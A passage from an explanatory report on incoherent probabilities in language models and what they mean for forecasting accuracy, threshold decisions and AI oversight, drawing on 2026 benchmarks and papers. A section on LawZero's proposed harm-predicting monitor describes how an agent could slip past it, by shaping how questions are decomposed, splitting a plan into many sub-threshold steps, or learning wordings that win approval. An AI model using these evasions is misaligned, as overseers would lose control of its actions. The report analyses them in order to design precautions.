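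Researchers could test roles in the same way, by giving a model the same case in several roles and checking whether the probabilities it states in one role predict its choices in another. If they do, it makes sense to attribute a credence to the model itself, but if they predict choices only within the same role, the credence belongs at most to the persona. If the model acts on a different probability once it drops the role, it was probably only performing when it stated the first one.

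Further training can also change a model's investment choices without teaching it anything new about investments. Zheng trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on invented positive restaurant reviews and another on invented negative ones. In the investment task, the first copy chose the stock 51% of the time and the second 42%.

Whether credences belong to the network or to each conversation also affects what counts as incoherence. In separate conversations, Gemini gave probabilities for a Democrat winning the 2028 election and for someone else winning that added up to 105%. These credences are incoherent if they belong to the network, but if they belong to each conversation, the two answers are more like a disagreement between two people who started with the same information.

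## What incoherence means for forecasting and oversight

People use language models' probabilities as forecasts, whether or not the numbers count as credences. By the end of 2026, the best systems predict ordinary yes-or-no events about as well as the best human forecasters, but a model's answers to related questions can still conflict.

### How accurate model forecasters are

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the 2026 results, they still took the top four places in the individual ranking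 and beat a combined team of all 274 AI systems by 12 points.

ForecastBench, another regular test, compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

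Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, is more sceptical. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI system. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some systems may be copying the market. When GPT-4.5 could see market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994.

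Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, made it harder for models to copy market prices. They asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, let them search only for material published before that date, and blocked known prediction-market sites. The betting site Polymarket offered a price for 54 of these questions. They scored forecasts by 100·(1 − √Brier score), so a constant 50% earns 50 points. Six models scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market, but with only 54 questions, gaps of this size could easily be chance. News articles can still quote market prices, so the test doesn't rule out copying entirely.

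Without search, every model did worse than the market. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found something similar with older Claude models that could not search. The models' Brier scores were only 0.024 to 0.033 better than that of a forecaster who always uses the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that forecasting agents now "understand probabilities add to 100%". But applying this rule across separate questions is harder. The GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested typically missed 100% by 22 points when they added its probabilities for an event and its opposite. Its Brier score was still 0.152, much better than a constant 50% would earn.

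A forecaster can be both useful and incoherent because small conflicts between its probabilities make any single answer only slightly less accurate. Suppose its probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 110%, and each is five points too high. This adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, an eighth of the gap between superforecasters and the best AI system in Good Judgment's figures. Someone who uses only one answer won't notice the conflict, but it starts to matter when a calculation combines several answers.

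### When several forecasts go into one calculation

Suppose a city estimates next year's flood damage by asking a model four separate yes-or-no questions. The model's answers lean towards one half, as in the earlier example about continents, so each equals 0.15 + 0.7·P:

| Flood | Damage | Right probability | Model's answer | Damage × right probability | Damage × answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
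| None | $0 | 70% | 64% | $0 | $0 |
| Minor | $1m | 15% | 25.5% | $0.15m | $0.26m |
| Moderate | $4m | 10% | 22% | $0.40m | $0.88m |
| Severe | $20m | 5% | 18.5% | $1.00m | $3.70m |
| Total | | 100% | 130% | $1.55m | $4.84m |

No answer is off by more than 13.5 percentage points, and the errors add only about 0.012 to the average Brier score, but the city's damage estimate is three times too high. Even after every answer is divided by 1.3 to make the total 100%, the estimate is still too high, at $3.72 million, because the rare, expensive flood still has too much probability.

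Comparing two forecasts can be just as misleading. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open problems for AI forecasters, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Suppose the right probabilities of a crash are 12% if the Democrats win and 10% if they lose. If the model answers 10% and 12%, each forecast is off by only two points, but together they wrongly imply that a Democratic win lowers the risk. Only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can score the other forecast. The law of total probability at least allows a check for coherence, because the model's overall probability of a crash should lie between its two conditional forecasts.

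### Several models, one question

Systems built from several AI agents may combine related forecasts even when no agent was told they were related. Kotawala (2026) tested this in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* with 100 partitions, such as the possible winners of an election. Four small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) each received yes-or-no questions about individual outcomes, without seeing the alternatives.

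In each of the 100 cases, the probabilities added up to something other than 100%. On the question of which party would win the 2026 election for governor of New York, they added up to 134%. The worst case was the question of which sector the AI start-up with the largest US stock market launch of 2026 would come from. The models gave the four possible sectors 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, a total of 250%. Even four answers of 50% would add up to only 200%, so a pull towards 50% can't fully explain this result.

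In a larger experiment, Kotawala made each model's answers coherent and then combined answers from different models, but conflicts still appeared in 94% of partitions. If one agent gives a Republican win 60% and another gives a Democratic win 60%, the system is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 120%, even though each agent may be coherent on its own. Kotawala proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent system only if no component's questions are logically linked to another's.

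To measure the conflict, Kotawala takes the distance from the combined answers p to the nearest coherent answers q:

ε = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₘ − qₘ)²].

For a partition into m outcomes, this usually equals the gap between the total and one, divided by √m. In the example of the start-ups, it is 1.497/2 = 0.749. A bettor's guaranteed profit is then at most √m·ε, where the bettor may trade a full ticket on each outcome. Here the limit is 2 × 0.749 = 1.50, and a bettor can reach it by selling the system a $1 ticket on each sector, collecting $2.50 and paying out $1. (The arbitrage profit defined earlier would be 0.37, because it limits the total stake to one.)

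This limits the betting loss but not the forecast error. The system's answers must be at least ε away from the true probabilities, because the true probabilities are coherent.

Better models were less incoherent, but the problem remained. When Kotawala repeated the test on 67 Polymarket partitions with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. For four outcomes, a distance of 0.072 corresponds to probabilities that add up to about 14 points more or less than 100%. GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning, and more capable models than these four now exist.

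Using different models is only part of the cause. When four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, the average distance was still 22% to 60% as large, depending on the type of question. Showing each model the full list of outcomes cut the average distance from 0.235 to 0.090 on the 100 partitions, while giving it search results raised the distance slightly, from 0.260 to 0.283, on a subset of 30. A frontier reasoning model that could consult the other models repeatedly produced no conflicts in 200 attempts, though it needed almost seven calls per outcome.

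How much the conflicts matter depends on how the probabilities are used. Kotawala simulated a bettor who divided a stake among the outcomes in proportion to the system's probabilities. Making the probabilities coherent before betting raised the bettor's return by about 12% per bet. For bettors whose own strategy already corrected the incoherence, the gain was about 0.6% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

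### Decisions that turn on one number

Suppose lowering a reservoir would cost $10 million and a dam failure would cost $100 million. The operator should lower the reservoir if the chance of failure is above 10%. A model gives a probability of 6% when the operator asks whether the dam will fail, which is a reason to do nothing. The same model gives 84% when asked whether the dam will hold, which implies a 16% chance of failure and is a reason to lower the reservoir.

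The harm from a wrong choice depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. Doing nothing costs $1 million more on average than lowering the reservoir if the probability is 11%, and $6 million more if it is 16%. The sum of the model's two answers is ten points away from 100%, less than half the typical gap for the GPT-5.1 forecaster.

Coherent answers can also fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident, which matters to anyone weighing a risk against a cost. In their test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-6 Astra had an expected calibration error of 0.058, compared with 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5. A user who only needs to know which events are more likely might be happy with either model, but the dam operator has a reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra.

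Thresholds also give people a reason to choose their questions carefully. Imagine a regulator who refuses a permit if a model puts the chance of a harmful leak above 15%. The evidence supports 5%, but the model gives equal shares a weight of 0.3 and the evidence a weight of 0.7, as in the earlier example about continents:

| Options in the question | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| A leak, or no leak | 18.5% |
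| A leak, or four outcomes without a leak | 9.5% |
| Four kinds of leak, or no leak | 27.5% |

The applicant would get the permit by splitting the safe outcome into four, and an opponent could block it by splitting the leak outcome. Real models, such as Jev in Joy's tests, are less predictable than this.

But an applicant can exploit the effect without predicting it, by trying ten versions of the question in private and submitting the lowest answer. If the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the lowest of ten will on average be almost eight points below the mean. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the question, or by averaging the answers to several versions that the applicant had no part in writing.

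### A predictor that decides what an agent may do

LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to use such probabilities to keep AI agents safe. Its proposed Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning it would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. When a separate AI agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

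In Potash's description, the system would use a component called the Predictor, which learns to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give to statements in ordinary language. The Predictor can answer a question directly. It can also work with a second component, the Explainer, which suggests explanations of the evidence. The Predictor then estimates how likely each explanation is and how likely the answer would be if it were true, and the system averages over the explanations. It averages partly because LawZero's researchers expect direct answers to be "potentially incoherent". Training also penalises conflicts between the probabilities of different explanations.

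If the two methods disagree, the choice between them can decide whether an action goes ahead. Suppose an agent proposes to install a software update at a water plant, and the limit is a 1% chance of harm. Asked directly, the Predictor gives 0.8%, so the system allows the update. But the Predictor also gives a 5% chance that the update has a hidden flaw, with a 30% chance of harm if it does and 0.2% if it doesn't. The overall chance of harm is then 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.002 ≈ 1.7%, so the system should block the update.

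An agent that could influence how the system broke down the question could therefore get around the limit, even without planning to. If training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, it might learn to describe its actions in whatever way tended to get approval.

A low limit on the probability of harm leaves little room for error in the Predictor's answers. If those answers lean very slightly towards one half, so that each equals 0.01 + 0.98·P, the Predictor would give an action with a 0.1% chance of harm a probability of 1.1%. A 1% limit would then block that action and almost every other one. The best models in Potash's test had average gaps of less than two percentage points between direct and case-by-case answers, but that test covered only probabilities between 10% and 90%.

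Coherence also won't help if the system checks the risk of each step but not of the whole plan. An agent could divide a plan into 20 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of harm. Every step would pass the 1% limit, although the whole plan would have a 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5% chance of harm. A coherent Predictor would give this figure only if the system queried it about the whole plan.

One precaution would be to break down each question in several ways and block the action if any answer is above the limit. That would make the limit harder to evade but would also stop more harmless actions. Another would be to call in a human when the answers disagree, since large gaps tend to go with large errors. In Kotawala's betting data, flagging every case with ε above about 0.15 caught 91% of the costliest quarter of bets, with false alarms in 3% of the rest. Part of this success follows from the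 definition of cost, which Kotawala measured as the amount a bet lost through incoherence, so coherent bets had no cost. The method also requires someone to specify the logical links between the questions, which is much harder for an agent's free-form plans than for election results.

### Finding errors when nobody knows the right answer

A system like Scientist AI might have to judge actions whose consequences no human expert can foresee. Its developers would then have no correct answers to compare with its probabilities. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed looking for answers that can't all be right. They tried this on three kinds of task:

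| Task | Rule that people can state | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating chess positions | Equivalent positions deserve the same evaluation | A chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent boards |
| Forecasting | A sports record can't get worse over time | GPT-4 predicted records that moved back and forth |
| Deciding on bail | A longer criminal record should not help a defendant | A model granted bail only after the researchers added a serious crime |

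Suppose a model predicts that the men's 100 metres record will be 9.55 seconds in 2030 and 9.57 seconds in 2035. Nobody knows either figure yet, but the record can't get slower, so at least one prediction is wrong. A person can spot this kind of contradiction even when the model is much better at the task than they are. For example, a weak chess player who can't judge a grandmaster's evaluation of a position can still notice if the grandmaster gives different evaluations to two mirror-image positions that should be valued equally.

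A model's probabilities may be coherent but wrong, because coherence checks compare its answers only with one another. Suppose an action has a 3% chance of causing a leak, a 1.5% chance of causing an explosion and no chance of causing both. A model that divides every probability of harm by three would give 1% for a leak, 0.5% for an explosion and 98.5% for no harm. These answers are coherent, but they put the total chance of harm at 1.5% when it is actually 4.5%. If the limit for approval were a 2% chance of harm, the model would wrongly approve the action.

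The checks also understate errors that the answers partly share. Suppose a model's answers to two wordings of the same question are each typically off by ten percentage points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The two answers will then typically differ by only about 4.5 points. A developer who took this gap as the model's typical error would underestimate that error by more than half.

Training a model to pass coherence checks can make them less informative, because the model's answers may then match one another but not the facts, as in two of Dragonevskiy's early runs. Kotawala similarly warns that correcting the answers afterwards may produce probabilities that are confidently wrong exactly where the original answers disagreed most. Auditors could therefore keep some checks out of training, compare answers before any correction, and score the model on events whose outcomes they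 will soon know.

### What ambiguity aversion would change

An assistant could also make poor choices because it avoids unknown odds. The tests so far can't establish whether models do this, and favouring known odds only to break ties would do no harm. But suppose a model has no reason to put an unknown chance above or below 50%, yet treats it like a known chance of 45%. It would then accept a chance of success almost five percentage points lower to avoid the unknown odds. It would tend to recommend established drugs, large suppliers and well-tested software, even when the evidence slightly favoured a newer alternative.

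The costs can be much higher when choices repeat, because an agent that avoids an option never learns how good it is. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and an old drug that works for 60% of them. A new drug works for either 55% or 80%, and both figures seem equally likely. A trial on 100 patients would almost always show which figure is right. The table gives the expected number of successful treatments, assuming that the trial gives the right answer:

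| Plan | If the new drug works for 55% | If it works for 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug for everyone | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| New drug for everyone | 550 | 800 | 675 |
| New drug for 100 patients, then the better drug | 595 | 800 | 697.5 |

A maxmin agent compares only the worst cases and gives everyone the old drug. It avoids a possible loss of five successes but gives up an average gain of 97.5.

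Caution is more useful when estimates for unfamiliar options tend to be too optimistic. An agent that compares many plans will often pick one whose estimate is too high. If ten plans are equally good and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five points, the best-looking plan will on average seem almost eight points better than it is. Estimates for plans with a long record have smaller errors, so penalising plans with unknown odds partly corrects the bias. An expected utility maximiser could get the same protection by moving its less certain estimates closer to the average, without giving up informative trials that use few resources.

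Developers may also want extra caution where a mistake would be irreversible. Suppose a predictor puts an action's chance of harm between 0.2% and 1.4%. With a limit of 1%, a system that used the middle of the range (0.8%) would allow the action, and one that used the top would block it. But blocking an action could also cause harm, for example by delaying an urgent repair to a pump, and the odds of that harm may be just as uncertain. A cautious system therefore has to apply the same worst-case reasoning to doing nothing.

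An assistant's attitude to ambiguity may also differ from its user's. In the Dutch survey of bets on the stock index, people's attitudes varied so much that no single attitude would suit everyone. An assistant could give its best estimate and a plausible range, and let users decide how much weight to give the uncertainty.
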